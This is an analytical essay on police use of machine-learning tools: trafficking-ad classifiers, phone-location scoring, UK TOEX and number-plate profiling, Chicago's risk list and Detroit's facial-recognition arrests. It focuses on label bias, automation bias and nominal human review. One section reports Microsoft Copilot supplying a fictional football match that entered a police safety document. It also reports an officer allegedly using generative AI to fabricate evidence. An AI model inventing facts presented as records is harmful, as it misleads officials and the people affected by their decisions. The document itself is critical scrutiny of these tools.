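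Some researchers therefore ask experts to guess which advertisements involve trafficking. Alvari, Shakarian and Snyder (2016), in *A Non-Parametric Learning Approach to Identify Online Human Trafficking*, gave the same 150 Backpage advertisements to a police officer who specialised in trafficking and to a trafficking survivor. The officer marked 38 as trafficking and the survivor marked 139. They agreed on 35 advertisements, 31 that both marked as trafficking and 4 that neither did. If each had marked the same number at random, they would be expected to agree on about 43.

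Alvari and colleagues trained a model on the sample, counting the 31 advertisements as positive and the other 119 as negative. The model flagged 145 further advertisements, and the experts confirmed 134 of them, a precision of 92%. Whether this is better than random selection depends on which expert's standard is used. The survivor had marked 93% of the original sample, so by that standard advertisements picked at random from the same pool would have done about as well. By the officer's standard, random picks would have scored 25%, and 92% would be a large improvement. Neither expert could check their judgments against what had happened to the people advertised.

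The 150 advertisements were also atypical, because Alvari and colleagues had first used a list of indicators to reduce about 20,000 listings to 999. The indicators included the words "we" and "our", more than one woman in an advertisement, a body weight under 110 pounds, a link to a massage business and an origin in countries such as China, Vietnam, Korea or Thailand. Each has some rationale. Low weight, for instance, was used as a sign of being under age. But two adult friends from Thailand who share a flat for safety would match several indicators.

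Indicators can also replace the expert entirely in labelling. In *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace*, Rodriguez Perez (2023) generated labels from rules. One rule marked a group of connected advertisements as positive if it contained several phone numbers. A model trained on those labels learns which texts go with several phone numbers, and a high test score means that it learned the rule.

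Training data from police files can also be biased. The Memex researchers took their positive examples from known or suspected cases that police shared with them, and drew most of their negative examples at random from the web. The police contacts worked in particular places, so a model could score well by recognising the names of those places. The mix of websites also differed, with Backpage supplying 52% of the positive advertisements and 45% of the negative ones. Hundman and colleagues proposed choosing new negative examples to match the positive ones on such features, which removes only the biases that someone has thought to look for.

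Police officials told the team they wanted specific clues more than a single score, so it began adding indicators to DIG, such as movement between cities or several women in one advertisement. A detective can check whether an advertisement mentions two women, and it is now the detective who judges whether that suggests trafficking.

Labels could also be more directly related to trafficking. *Unmasking human trafficking risk in commercial sex* connects deceptive recruitment offers to sex advertisements in other places and treats the paths between them as likely trafficking routes. Unlike owning two phones, deception is part of the definition of trafficking. But a likely route between two cities doesn't show that any particular woman was deceived.

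### Finding massage businesses from phone locations

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), whose authors include Freeman and Bott from the Alabama advertising project, scores businesses by how their customers move. A commercial supplier provided anonymised phone location data from 2024 for 19,567 American businesses with "massage" or "spa" in their names. The researchers used these data to calculate 28 features for each business in each week, including when visitors came, how long they stayed and how far away they lived.

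The labels again came from phone numbers. If a business's number appeared in an advertisement on an adult services website, the study counted the business as illicit for that week, which identified 920 businesses. The researchers did not assume that the other 18,647 were lawful. In each of 50 rounds, their software drew a random sample of weeks from these unlabelled businesses, temporarily treated those weeks as lawful and trained a classifier to tell them from the known illicit weeks. It then averaged the scores from the 50 rounds. An illicit business that had never advertised should resemble the known ones and so have a high average score.

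To test this, the researchers hid a fifth of the known illicit weeks among the unlabelled ones. The model scored a hidden week above an unlabelled one 97% of the time. When they instead kept whole businesses out of the training data, the figure fell to 83%. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the second combines each business's weeks into one score. But in the first test, the training data usually included other weeks from the same business, so the model may have relied partly on recognising the address. Two features, the size of the surrounding census area and the county's politics, barely change from week to week. They accounted for 35% of the model's performance by the study's measure, although high-risk and low-risk businesses did not differ on them. The researchers' explanation is that these two features adjust the others to local conditions.

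The 83% is the better guide for police, who want to find businesses they don't already know about. In that test, the top tenth of the ranking contained 53% of the known illicit businesses, about five times what random choice would find. If the same share held for all 19,567 businesses, the top tenth would contain 1,957, including about 488 known cases. Nobody knows how many of the other 1,469 are illicit. Many could be, since the anti-trafficking organisation Polaris estimates that there are 9,000 illicit businesses of this kind in the country. Others may be lawful businesses with regular local customers who come after work. The study found this pattern among high-scoring businesses but acknowledges that lawful ones may share it.

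The researchers present location data as a way to find businesses that avoid advertising online. Their test can't establish this, because every known case in it had advertised. They use "illicit" to mean selling sex, and they state that the study cannot distinguish trafficking from voluntary sex work. Flagging a business where everyone works by choice therefore counts as a success for the model.

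### Active search

In active search, the investigator answers questions while the software is still building the network. *RedThread* (Rabbany, Bayani and Dubrawski, 2018) presents a system that starts from one lead and looks for advertisements connected to it. The system shows how each result connects to that lead and uses the investigator's feedback to decide where to search next. If a detective keeps accepting links based on photographs and rejecting links based on stock phrases, the system gives photographs more weight. In experiments, it learned which types of evidence mattered, and Rabbany and colleagues report that this knowledge could carry over to other cases.

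The detective judges one connection at a time, before a false one leads the software to add more advertisements, rather than approving a finished cluster. In the Reyes case, the software might have shown a detective the possible match between "D. Reyes" in the hotel register and Dana Reyes. With only a surname and an initial to go on, a careful detective would have rejected the match, or at least phoned the hotel.

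But the detective's answers are now the labels, so their accuracy depends on what the detective knows. The detective can check a shared phone number by looking at the page. For a proposed common author, the detective can only read both texts and decide whether they sound alike, which repeats the software's comparison by eye. Answering yes then teaches the system to give style more weight without any new evidence. Any later use of the learned weights would repeat the mistake. An option to answer "unknown" would help if the software did not treat it as a yes.

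Active search also assumes that its first lead is sound. It explains every new advertisement by its connection to that lead, so the case still grows if the lead is an innocent person.

### Who bears the errors

People who sell sex by choice are the most exposed to harm, because these systems search their advertisements. A false link can make an independent worker look like part of an organisation. Even a correct link can do harm, such as one between two women who share a phone to screen clients. Selling sex is a crime in most of the United States, so a trafficking inquiry can end in an arrest even if police find no trafficking.

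Migrants face additional risks. Some indicators refer directly to Asian origin, and a shared translator can look like a common organiser. A police visit may lead to deportation for someone without secure immigration status, even if the suspicion was wrong.

Victims can appear in the file as organisers, and police who arrest a victim as an organiser lose their best witness. Saxena and colleagues note that many victims have no control over their advertisements. If a trafficker makes a woman answer customers on her own phone, her number appears in the advertisement and the phone company's records show her name. The software then labels her as the vendor. Each advertisement the trafficker posts with her number makes her look more central, while the trafficker may not appear in the network at all.

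Besides objecting to inaccuracy, sex workers' rights groups argue that police attention is itself dangerous for people who sell sex, who can lose their home, their children or their right to stay in the country. They also argue that monitoring drives people away from the websites where they find and screen clients, and that fear of the police discourages real victims from asking for help. On this view, a more accurate model could do more harm because it would find more people. The studies described here tested their models on stored data, so they can't measure these harms. The objection is strongest against the massage study, which aims to detect the sale of sex whether or not anyone is coerced. It is weaker when police use a tool to find more victims of a known trafficker.

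### Whether the tools only set priorities

Developers reply that a result from their tools is not an accusation. According to *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, the aim is to help police prioritise resources rather than to identify trafficking directly. Saxena and colleagues advise police to use the results to aid investigations, not as direct evidence. *Hidden in Plain Sight* proposes using its scores to decide which businesses to inspect first.

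Predicted risk may help police decide what to investigate. They cannot investigate everyone, so they already choose, and complaints from neighbours may reflect prejudice as much as knowledge. Rodriguez Perez cites a 2015 estimate that 5.5% of advertisements involve trafficking, though this may be far off. At that rate, 550 of 10,000 advertisements would involve trafficking. A model that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would flag 495 correctly and 945 wrongly. About 34% of the flagged advertisements would then involve trafficking, roughly six times the share in a random selection.

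Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people behind the 945. If an analyst compares their advertisements with existing tip-offs and closes the file, the harm is small, but the police still hold a record. If the next step is a watchlist entry, as it was for Dana Reyes, the priority leads to a traffic stop. Inspecting massage businesses can involve surveillance and undercover operations, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight*. The advice not to use a score as evidence would help a defendant at trial, but police record, stop and surveil people long before a trial.

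The reply is more convincing when the suspicion didn't come from the software and the ranking only suggests which of 300 old advertisements to read first. A bad ranking then mostly wastes time. When the software searches all of a city's advertisements or massage businesses, the people on the list may never have been suspected before, and the score is the only reason for looking at them.

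## Police AI in England and Wales, 2025 and 2026

Police in England and Wales use network analysis in live trafficking cases, and much of the data comes from phones. The Tackling Organised Exploitation programme (TOEX) supplies forces with analysts and software for investigating modern slavery, child sexual abuse and "county lines" gangs, which move drugs between towns and often use children to carry them. One of its programs, the Data Analysis and Review Tool (DART), analyses large amounts of digital data to identify communication patterns and relationships between suspects, according to the UK government's August 2025 news release *Police to get cutting edge technology to tackle grooming gangs*.

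Neither that release nor the TOEX Programme's *TOEX E-Magazine* (2025) explains how DART decides that two people have a relationship. Phone records have one advantage over advertisements, which are written to attract customers, because they automatically log which phones were in contact and when. But an investigator still has to work out who was using each phone. If police seized Dana Reyes's phone in the invented case, the week when Mia borrowed it would look like a week of Dana arranging appointments for someone else. An analyst might notice that the writing style changed, or that Dana's friends stopped hearing from her, but would have to read the messages to do so, and the tool is supposed to save that work.

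In August 2025 the government provided £426,000 to extend TOEX's tools from 13 forces to all 43, or about £14,000 for each new force. Officers can use the tools in any criminal investigation. By early September, 26 forces had signed up frontline users.

The government reported that the first 13 forces had used the tools 12,500 times, saving 16,000 investigator hours and more than £20 million. These figures cover all the tools, not just DART. The hours are believable, at about 77 minutes per use, but £20 million divided by 16,000 hours is £1,250 an hour, far more than an investigator costs. Most of the financial saving must come from something else, perhaps translators' fees, since another TOEX tool translates text from seized phones in bulk.

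That counts as a saving only if police would otherwise have paid for the translation. In the TOEX Programme's *Evaluation Pack 2025*, an Essex detective says that without TOEX, getting phones downloaded and messages translated might have taken over a year, "if at all within force". If messages would otherwise have gone untranslated, the tool saved no money on them but let police read them, which may well be worth more than a saving.

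### What TOEX counts as success

The evaluation pack covers April to June 2025 and lists 17 performance indicators. The most concrete is the number of "disruptions", which are recorded actions that hinder offenders. TOEX had contributed to 982 disruptions since it began, 87 of which involved its technical tools, although it started assessing those only in September 2023. It had also referred 997 people for safeguarding.

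Some of the cases behind these totals are impressive. In Cardiff, police suspected a man of using children to sell drugs and taking girls to various addresses for sex, but the victims would not cooperate. TOEX analysts obtained call records that identified victims and associates. An analyst then noticed that the man's phone data placed him in a particular area, which led to his arrest. He was convicted of a modern slavery offence and a drug offence and sentenced to seven years. Police already suspected him before the analysts obtained the phone records, which supported the suspicion independently, as the saved advertisements did in Rosado's case in Manhattan.

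A London case started with anonymous handwritten letters naming members of a group suspected of trafficking women. Analysts found current phone numbers and addresses for the five main suspects and linked 19 women to the group's brothel. Police and support workers spoke to the women they found there. Any of the 19 links could have been wrong, but the first consequence for the woman was a conversation and an offer of help.

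Like the Alabama project's count of potential victims, though, these totals leave out the leads that went nowhere.

Two of the other indicators could hardly show a failure. Police give each investigation a risk score, and for this period the pack describes three scores that rose, three that fell and four that stayed the same. According to the pack, TOEX's support can raise a score by uncovering more danger or lower it by enabling police to act. Both explanations are reasonable, but together they make a change in either direction count as a sign of TOEX's influence.

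The second indicator rates how well placed an agency is to deal with a threat. When this rating changed, it improved almost three times as often as it got worse. But the pack says an improvement often reflects the start of specialist support. TOEX is such support, so its arrival could improve the rating before its analysts had found anything. The pack also says it cannot separate TOEX's effect from other factors.

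TOEX also surveys the investigators it works for, and all 166 respondents said they would recommend TOEX to a colleague. It asked them about communication, deadlines and whether the final product was useful and easy to understand. These questions measure satisfaction with the service, and an investigator can be very satisfied with a chart that later proves wrong, particularly if it agreed with what they already thought.

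The published indicators do not record how often analysts rejected a link, translation or profile that a tool produced, or how many of the ones they accepted turned out to be wrong. The Home Office has independently evaluated the translation and transcription tools. According to the e-magazine, it found that they produced faster results and reduced delays. These findings do not show whether people caught the tools' mistakes.

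Police could easily count rejections if the software prompted analysts for a reason each time. The count alone would not show whether analysts were checking properly, and neither does the 95% agreement rate for VioGén, the Spanish risk tool. To find out, police could have a second analyst recheck a random sample without seeing the first analyst's decisions.

The pack's closest example of a rejection is a case in Sussex. Police suspected someone of running a brothel, and other forces had previously investigated the same person. A TOEX analyst set out several possible explanations and checked which ones the evidence supported or contradicted, a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. Other analysts reviewed the result. A Sussex detective inspector said the report helped to justify closing the investigation.

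This case shows how review can help, because the analyst looked for evidence against the original suspicion. However, some effects of the investigation remained after it closed. TOEX had submitted 49 intelligence reports during the case and had told the force that three other people in the call records might pose a risk to women. It also recommended ten safeguarding referrals, but the inspector said that no additional safeguarding was required. It is unclear from the two accounts whether anyone acted on those recommendations.

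Intelligence reports can also be the main product of a case. In London, a user of an adult services website reported that an account might be linked to trafficking and under-age sex workers. TOEX found that the account had several phone numbers, charged low prices and offered only "in-call" appointments, where the client visits the seller. It describes the low prices and in-call appointments as common indicators of possible exploitation. TOEX then submitted 14 reports, which included the names of the phones' subscribers, and closed its part of the case. The allegation was serious enough to justify looking into the account, but an independent sex worker with little money could match the same indicators, and a friend who had lent her a phone would then be named in police records.

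In another case, TOEX helped police investigate a suspected brothel in the north-east of England. Police arrested 11 suspects and made seven referrals to the National Referral Mechanism, the UK's system for identifying trafficking victims. Four of those arrested were charged with immigration offences and were awaiting deportation. The pack mentions no trafficking charges. Trafficking may still have taken place, but a count of arrests or disruptions would not show whether it had.

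### Searching for suspicious journeys

TOEX's analysts usually start with a suspect. A newer police tool starts with everyone who drives past certain cameras.

Police have traditionally used automated number-plate cameras to find cars they already know about. An officer enters a registration number, and the system reports where the car has been or alerts a patrol when it passes. Officers stopped Dana Reyes this way. In *Police given AI tech to track 'suspicious' car journeys*, Wilding and Hymas used police documents to describe an app called "find and profile", which starts from a type of journey rather than a known car. It uses machine learning to search the cameras' records for journeys that resemble those of county lines gangs, then identifies vehicles for police to stop.

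The regional organised crime unit for north-west England tried the app first, and it later spread to three of the nine regional units in England and Wales. The documents show plans for a national rollout called Operation Ignition and mention that the app could be used for other types of crime.

Chris Todd, who chairs the police chiefs' data and analytics board, described the project as a small, exploratory pilot that uses a very small subset of the camera data, is not connected to the national number-plate system and is overseen by an ethics panel. According to the police chiefs' own data protection assessment, the project may collect millions of registration numbers. A very small subset could still include that many, because the cameras record more than 100 million vehicle locations a day, and 1% of that is more than a million.

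Small error rates matter more in this kind of search than when police look up a known car. Suppose the app examines a million vehicles, 200 of them used by gangs. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it will flag 180 gang vehicles and about 1,000 unconnected ones. Roughly six out of seven flagged drivers would have nothing to do with county lines. They might be care workers, couriers or separated parents who make the same trip every fortnight.

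A list like that could still be useful if someone checked it against other intelligence before sending a patrol. A flagged car whose owner also appears in a victim's statement deserves attention. The harm comes when the patrol receives only the alert, as in Dana Reyes's case, and treats ordinary nervousness as confirmation.

Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch objects to the search even if it is accurate, because its scale exposes millions of innocent people's journeys to analysis. He points out that the cameras were introduced to counter terrorism but police now use them to enforce driving rules. William Webster, the government's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, argues for a "safe space" in which police can try out new technology under supervision. The two positions are partly compatible, since a supervised trial could also limit which crimes the app may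 be used for later. The documents show that police were considering using it for other crimes while the trial was still under way.

### Human review "in name only"

It was hard to say how many AI tools police had until a group of universities tried to count them. Their project, PROBabLE Futures, studies AI that produces estimates instead of certain answers. Its interim report, *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Lawal et al., 2025), gave facial recognition, risk prediction and large language models as examples. The full study, *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (Lawal, Kotsoglou et al., 2026), followed in June 2026 and combined the map with interviews of people in policing, prosecution, the Bar, government, oversight bodies and technology companies.

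The researchers identified 70 tools. According to a summary by Northumbria University, which led the project, 27 were in live use and about 34 were in trials or pilots. *England and Wales*, an August 2026 article by the civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, also counts 27 in live use but only 27 in trials. It lists more than a dozen others as "experiments" or unknown uses, so the difference may come from how these tools were classified. Companies supplied just over half of the tools.

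Lincolnshire Police use an AI tool called CESIUM, which searches the force's systems for signs that a child is at risk of exploitation. West Yorkshire Police use another to score how likely a person is to reoffend. About 40% of the tools use generative AI, which creates text or other material, for at least one task.

The study found benefits in transcription, redaction, crime analysis and identifying vulnerable people, where police had matched a tool to a clear problem and evaluated it properly. It also found that the human in the loop often exists in name only and gives a false sense of assurance. Gibbons, in *Research details risk of AI adoption outpacing governance and human-in-the-loop failings*, quotes the study as calling such arrangements "performative".

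The researchers based this finding on interviews they conducted between May 2025 and January 2026. Interviews are a good way to learn how people work when nobody is inspecting them, and an officer who admits to approving outputs unread has little reason to lie. But interviews cannot show how often officers do this or how many errors get through as a result. TOEX's missing rejection count would help to show this.

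The study also warns that when a tool is nearly always right, people may stop checking it, so its rare errors are more likely to go unnoticed. A better tool can therefore leave more mistakes in the files. In an invented example, a mediocre tool gets 100 of every 1,000 items wrong, and a wary reviewer catches 80 of the errors, leaving 20. A new version gets only 30 wrong, but the reviewer trusts it and catches just three, leaving 27.

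Improved accuracy can more than offset this effect. If a later version makes only ten errors and the reviewer catches one, nine remain, which is fewer than before. A police force would need to measure both the tool's errors and how many the reviewer catches to know whether fewer were getting through. Even if fewer were, the nine people affected would have less protection than the signature on their file suggests.

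### When one tool feeds another

Errors become harder to catch when one tool's output is the next tool's input. Lawal and colleagues examine this as a separate risk, and one of their study's 26 recommendations is for more research into such chains.

Suppose Dana Reyes had left a friend a voice message in Spanish saying "I lent her my phone for the week". One program transcribes it correctly. A second translates it as "I gave her a phone for the week". A third summarises several hundred messages and writes that Reyes supplies phones to other women. A fourth scores suspects, and it raises her score because it has learned to associate supplying phones with organisers. The only error was a slight mistranslation, and each later program's output was reasonable given the text it received.

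The detective at the end of the process sees a plausible sentence and a high score, and would have to go back to the recording with a Spanish speaker to find the mistake. A bilingual officer checking the translation could have caught it in seconds. Adding a reviewer at the translation stage, where the error is still visible, would help much more than adding another at the end.

If four programs in a chain each handle 97% of items correctly, and their errors are independent and never corrected, only about 89% of items come through without an error. Real chains can do better, for instance when other messages make it obvious that Mia returned the phone, or worse, because a garbled recording may cause errors at every stage.

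Mistakes like these can change what happens to a case. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 policing tasks that language models could perform and 17 risks of using them, with more than 40 examples of how these risks could affect a case's progress. Evdoxia Taka, a PROBabLE Futures researcher, told Statewatch that if a program inadvertently adds something to a witness statement, a weak case may look stronger, and prosecutors may charge someone whose case should have been dropped.

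Some AI analysis leads police to evidence that does not depend on the analysis. TOEX's team in south-west England built a tool that searches millions of lines from online chat rooms for keywords and locations, to find people who may be abusing children. The team later added a language model to help score and rank the users. The TOEX Programme credits the project with two arrests of people who had travelled a long way believing they would abuse a child. The journeys were strong evidence regardless of the software's scores, but they provide no information about the users it ranked too low for anyone to investigate.

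### The match that never took place

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police referred in an official document to a match between the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv and the London club West Ham, who had never played each other. The document was for Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which brings together the council, the emergency services and others to advise on large events. It covered the risks of Maccabi's match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November. In October the group decided that Maccabi's supporters should not attend.

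Parliament's Home Affairs Committee questioned the chief constable, Craig Guildford, on 6 January 2026. Guildford said that the force did not use AI for this work. He said an officer had looked in the system that football officers use for reports of past matches, found nothing relevant and then searched Google. A few days later he wrote to the committee to correct this, saying he had only just learned that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

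The officer who made the search was the first person who could have caught the error. The football system had no report of the match, which was a reason to doubt that it had happened. The officer apparently treated the missing report as a gap to fill and accepted the answer that filled it. This is a clear case of automation bias, because the officer already had evidence against that answer.

Other officers had the next chance to catch the error when they reviewed the material before it went to the advisory group. They would not have needed any knowledge of AI, since a quick look at a list of West Ham's past fixtures would have revealed it. Members of the group could have checked too, but they had less reason to, because a claim in a police document looks as if police have already checked it.

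By the January hearing, everyone knew that the match was fictional, but the force still gave the wrong explanation for it because nobody had recorded that the claim came from Copilot. A note of the source beside the sentence would have warned the reviewers in October and kept the chief constable from misinforming Parliament at the hearing.

Copilot's error does not fully explain the ban. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the force's work for the home secretary and reported in January 2026 that it contained other inaccuracies, including exaggerated claims about violence when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. He concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. That bias helps to explain why so many people missed the fictional match, which they could easily have checked and had the power to remove. Of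 Sterz and colleagues' conditions, fitting intentions was the one most in doubt.

### Allegations in Derbyshire

The West Midlands error seems to have been an accident, but the allegation in Derbyshire is of deliberate misuse. According to Statewatch, an officer there is accused of using generative AI to produce evidence in several cases, and the accusations include perverting the course of justice. On 12 November 2026, TechRadar's *AI misuse in policing is a warning for any organization handling sensitive evidence* still described the matter as an investigation into alleged misuse.

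If the allegations prove true, a rule requiring the officer to review the AI's output would not have helped, because the officer was the one misusing it. Someone else would have had to compare the material with its supposed source, such as a recording or a witness. The defence can sometimes do this, but only if it knows AI was involved.

About a month after the case made headlines, the government announced plans for every police force to use AI to review and summarise evidence by 2027. The plan could reduce the backlog, which is a real problem. Summarising existing evidence differs from creating it, but both produce fluent text that looks like an officer's work, so both need a record of which words a program wrote.

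### PoliceAI and its public register

The government launched the National Centre for AI in Policing, known as PoliceAI, in June 2026. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of a major expansion of AI across UK policing. Andy Marsh, who heads the College of Policing, wants the centre to test tools rigorously and then "spread them like wildfire through policing".

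Testing tools once, centrally, could prevent many repeated mistakes. At present, each of the 43 forces can buy software and learn its faults separately. A national model exists for deciding what technology to buy, but Statewatch reports that, according to Webster, the commissioner's office found "no evidence" of forces following it. However, a weakness in a central test would affect every force using the tool, so it is important that outsiders can see what the centre has approved and why.

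PoliceAI has promised a public register of how forces use AI. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reported that the first version was expected in autumn 2026. According to a government factsheet quoted by Statewatch, the register is expected to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, so police could leave out details to protect investigations, national security or commercial interests. Completing the register appears to be voluntary. The government "expects" chief constables to do so and says it will act if they do not.

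Police have good reasons to keep some details secret. If they published exactly which journeys the number-plate app flags as suspicious, gangs would change their routes. But they could safely publish how many drivers the app flagged, how many of them officers stopped, in how many of those stops officers found anything, and how many outputs TOEX's analysts reject. A register that listed only each tool's name and purpose would not have helped anyone in Birmingham, because it would have described Copilot as an office assistant.

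The campaign group Liberty accepts that Parliament cannot pass a new law every time police want to try something, so it argues for one adaptable legal framework and a regulator with the power to hold police to account. Statewatch reports that no specific law governs police use of AI in England and Wales, although general rules such as data protection law still apply. The government plans to legislate on facial recognition, but most of the 70 tools on the universities' map would still have no specific rules.

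## Chicago's list of high-risk people and Detroit's face matches

Police in Chicago and Detroit spent years using software that was meant to leave decisions to officers. Chicago's Strategic Subject List named people at high risk of gun violence so that police could try to prevent it. Detroit's facial recognition system suggested who the person in a photograph might be. Police in both cities gave the output more weight than its stated purpose allowed. Evaluations, an inspector general's review and a lawsuit later produced more evidence of what officers did with the output than exists for most of the tools in England and Wales.

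### Predicting who would be killed

The Chicago Police Department developed its list with the Illinois Institute of Technology, using $3.8 million in federal grants, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The first version used a simple form of network analysis. Each point was a person with an arrest record, and a link between two people meant that police had arrested them together.

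The model drew on research showing that people connected to homicide victims are more likely to be killed themselves. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) explains that the model counted how many of a person's co-arrestees had later become homicide victims, and how many other people arrested with those co-arrestees had later become victims. It counted links from the past five years and gave recent ones more weight. Each additional link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before.

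Suppose police had once arrested Dana Reyes and Mia together, and someone later killed Mia. Dana would have one direct link to a victim, and a third person arrested separately with Dana would have one indirect link. Neither would need to have hurt anyone, because the model estimated their risk of being killed, not their risk of killing someone else.

The department planned to list the 20 people with the highest scores in each of its 22 districts, plus everyone whose score reached the model's maximum. Staff at headquarters then changed some of the names based on their own intelligence information. The final list, issued in March 2013, had 426 people.

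District commanders decided what to do with these names. Headquarters gave no specific instructions but encouraged them to use existing anti-gang programmes where possible. Saunders and colleagues at RAND conducted 43 interviews with commanders or their deputies and observed 48 presentations at management meetings. More than two thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. In most districts, the plan was to visit the people on the list or approach them if an officer happened to notice them.

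One district did something closer to prevention. Its commander or a deputy visited people with a representative of a charity that helped former offenders, and told them or their families that they were in danger. But at some management meetings, senior officers suggested finding ways to detain listed people for longer instead of arresting them for minor offences, even though the list was meant to predict who would be murdered.

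### The RAND evaluation

Saunders and colleagues first found that homicides across the city fell by about four a month after the list came out. To test whether the list was responsible, they reran the analysis with false starting dates. They found a similar fall when they used each of the six months before the list existed, so they attributed the change to a trend that had already begun.

The researchers then tried to find out what happened to the people on the list. The department would not assign people to it at random, so the study needed a comparison group. The researchers started with 17,754 people who were not on the list but had at least one direct or indirect link to a homicide victim. They estimated each person's probability *p* of being listed from age, arrest record, police contacts, links and other characteristics, and weighted that person by *p*/(1 − *p*). An unlisted person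 with a probability of 0.5 counted as one person, while someone with a probability of 0.1 counted as a ninth of a person. The weighted group closely resembled the people on the list but had somewhat lower risk scores and fewer indirect links, so the researchers adjusted for those differences too.

Over the following year, people on the list showed no statistically significant difference from the comparison group in their likelihood of being shot or killed. They were about 50% more likely to have a police encounter recorded on a contact card and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

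The arrest result is based on only 14 people arrested for shootings, nine on the list and five in the matched group. The published estimate and its standard error imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 6.7, so the true effect could be small or very large. The study also tested several outcomes, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

Another problem with the comparison is that headquarters staff used their own intelligence when deciding whom to list. If they added people they already suspected of shootings, those people would have been more likely to be arrested even without a list. The researchers could match people on arrest records but not on what an officer had heard from an informant.

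The list identified people in unusual danger, but its predictions were far from precise. In the year after it came out, three of the 426 people on it (0.7%) were killed, compared with about 0.4% of unlisted people with a link to a victim and 0.003% of residents without a criminal record. The other 402 of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were not on the list.

### How a list of potential victims became a list of suspects

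The department told the researchers that the additional arrests occurred because police looked at people on the list as possible suspects when there was a shooting. The evaluation fits this explanation reasonably well. Additional police contact explained almost none of the increase in arrests, which suggests that more frequent stops did not cause it.

No one had to change the list's purpose for this to happen, because it named people connected to violence and detectives with an unsolved shooting needed names. The first version did not distinguish people likely to be attacked from people likely to attack someone, so Dana Reyes's entry would have looked the same as a gunman's. If detectives checked the list after every shooting, they would investigate her more often than an otherwise similar person who wasn't on it.

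Saunders and colleagues suggest that the list may also have improved justice by helping police identify more people who had shot someone. Their study counted arrests, not convictions, so it doesn't establish how many of the nine were guilty. Even if all nine were, the list would have helped police respond to shootings, with no detectable success in preventing them.

### From 426 names to almost 400,000

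When RAND published its evaluation in August 2016, the department said it was already using version 5. The software now estimated a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. It no longer used the co-arrest network, and instead used the person's age at their latest arrest, how often they had been shot or assaulted, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, recent trends in their involvement in crime, and gang affiliation. The developers reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a large improvement, but the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

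The software now scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, whether or not a court had convicted them. In July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, and these could include someone arrested once for certain kinds of speeding. The programme was intended to protect potential victims, so it was a serious omission that gunshot victims with no arrest record could not be scored. The department had no identification number for people it had never arrested.

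Officers often misunderstood what a score meant. One district commander estimated 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said all of them were gang members. According to the department's own data, 16.3% of them were confirmed gang members. The only training material for commanders dated from version 3 and still described the co-arrest network. Two commanders told the inspector general they knew of no formal training.

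From March 2015, officers also mentioned the scores in the narratives of arrest reports. All sworn officers could look them up, and the sheriff's office had access too. Prosecutors sometimes received them with a defendant's records. Senior police staff nevertheless told the inspector general that no outside agency had access to the scores.

Several uses of the scores went beyond prevention. District commanders could use a score as one of ten criteria for selecting people for a programme of tougher prosecution. Even under the programme that offered social services, someone visited because of a high score might face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The inspector general warned that this could in effect punish people for crimes they had not been convicted of.

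Arrests counted towards later scores, so an arrest prompted by the list could make the same person look more dangerous in the next version. This feedback would have been slow, because the department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Officers relied on scores that left out more than two years of events.

The department replaced the list with a sixth model in January 2019 and closed the programme on 1 November that year, a month after its federal grant ended. The inspector general advised it to delete the scores from its databases and make sure outside agencies could no longer see them. Deleting them would not automatically remove a score that an officer had already typed into an arrest report.

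### Robert Williams and the photo line-up

Facial recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe image, with a database of known faces and returns the most similar ones. An examiner then decides whether any of them is good enough to pass on as a lead. If the person in the probe image is not in the database, the software can still return similar faces, but they all belong to other people.

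Detroit's police have used facial recognition since 2017. They adopted their first policy on it in 2019, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The article also describes the rule that a match can provide a lead but can't be the only basis for an arrest.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shoplifting offence he had not committed. Face recognition software had suggested him as a match, and a detective had then put his photograph in a line-up. The person who picked it out had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the shop's security video. Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective then obtained a warrant by leaving important facts out of the application. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, says in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the city had no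 policy on face recognition when police ran the search.

Police had also arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019, although he had tattoos covering both arms and the suspect did not. In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reported that she was eight months pregnant and that the carjacker had not been visibly pregnant. By then Detroit had a policy on face matches, but a line-up could appear to satisfy it, because officers then had a match and a witness, which looked like two pieces of evidence.

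According to ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, every known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit resulted from a line-up based on a match. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told Michigan Public that police had in effect used a computer to create a "rigged lineup". The software selects someone who looks like the suspect, and the witness then recognises the resemblance. The witness seems to confirm the match, but this corroboration is contaminated because the match is the reason that face is in the line-up.

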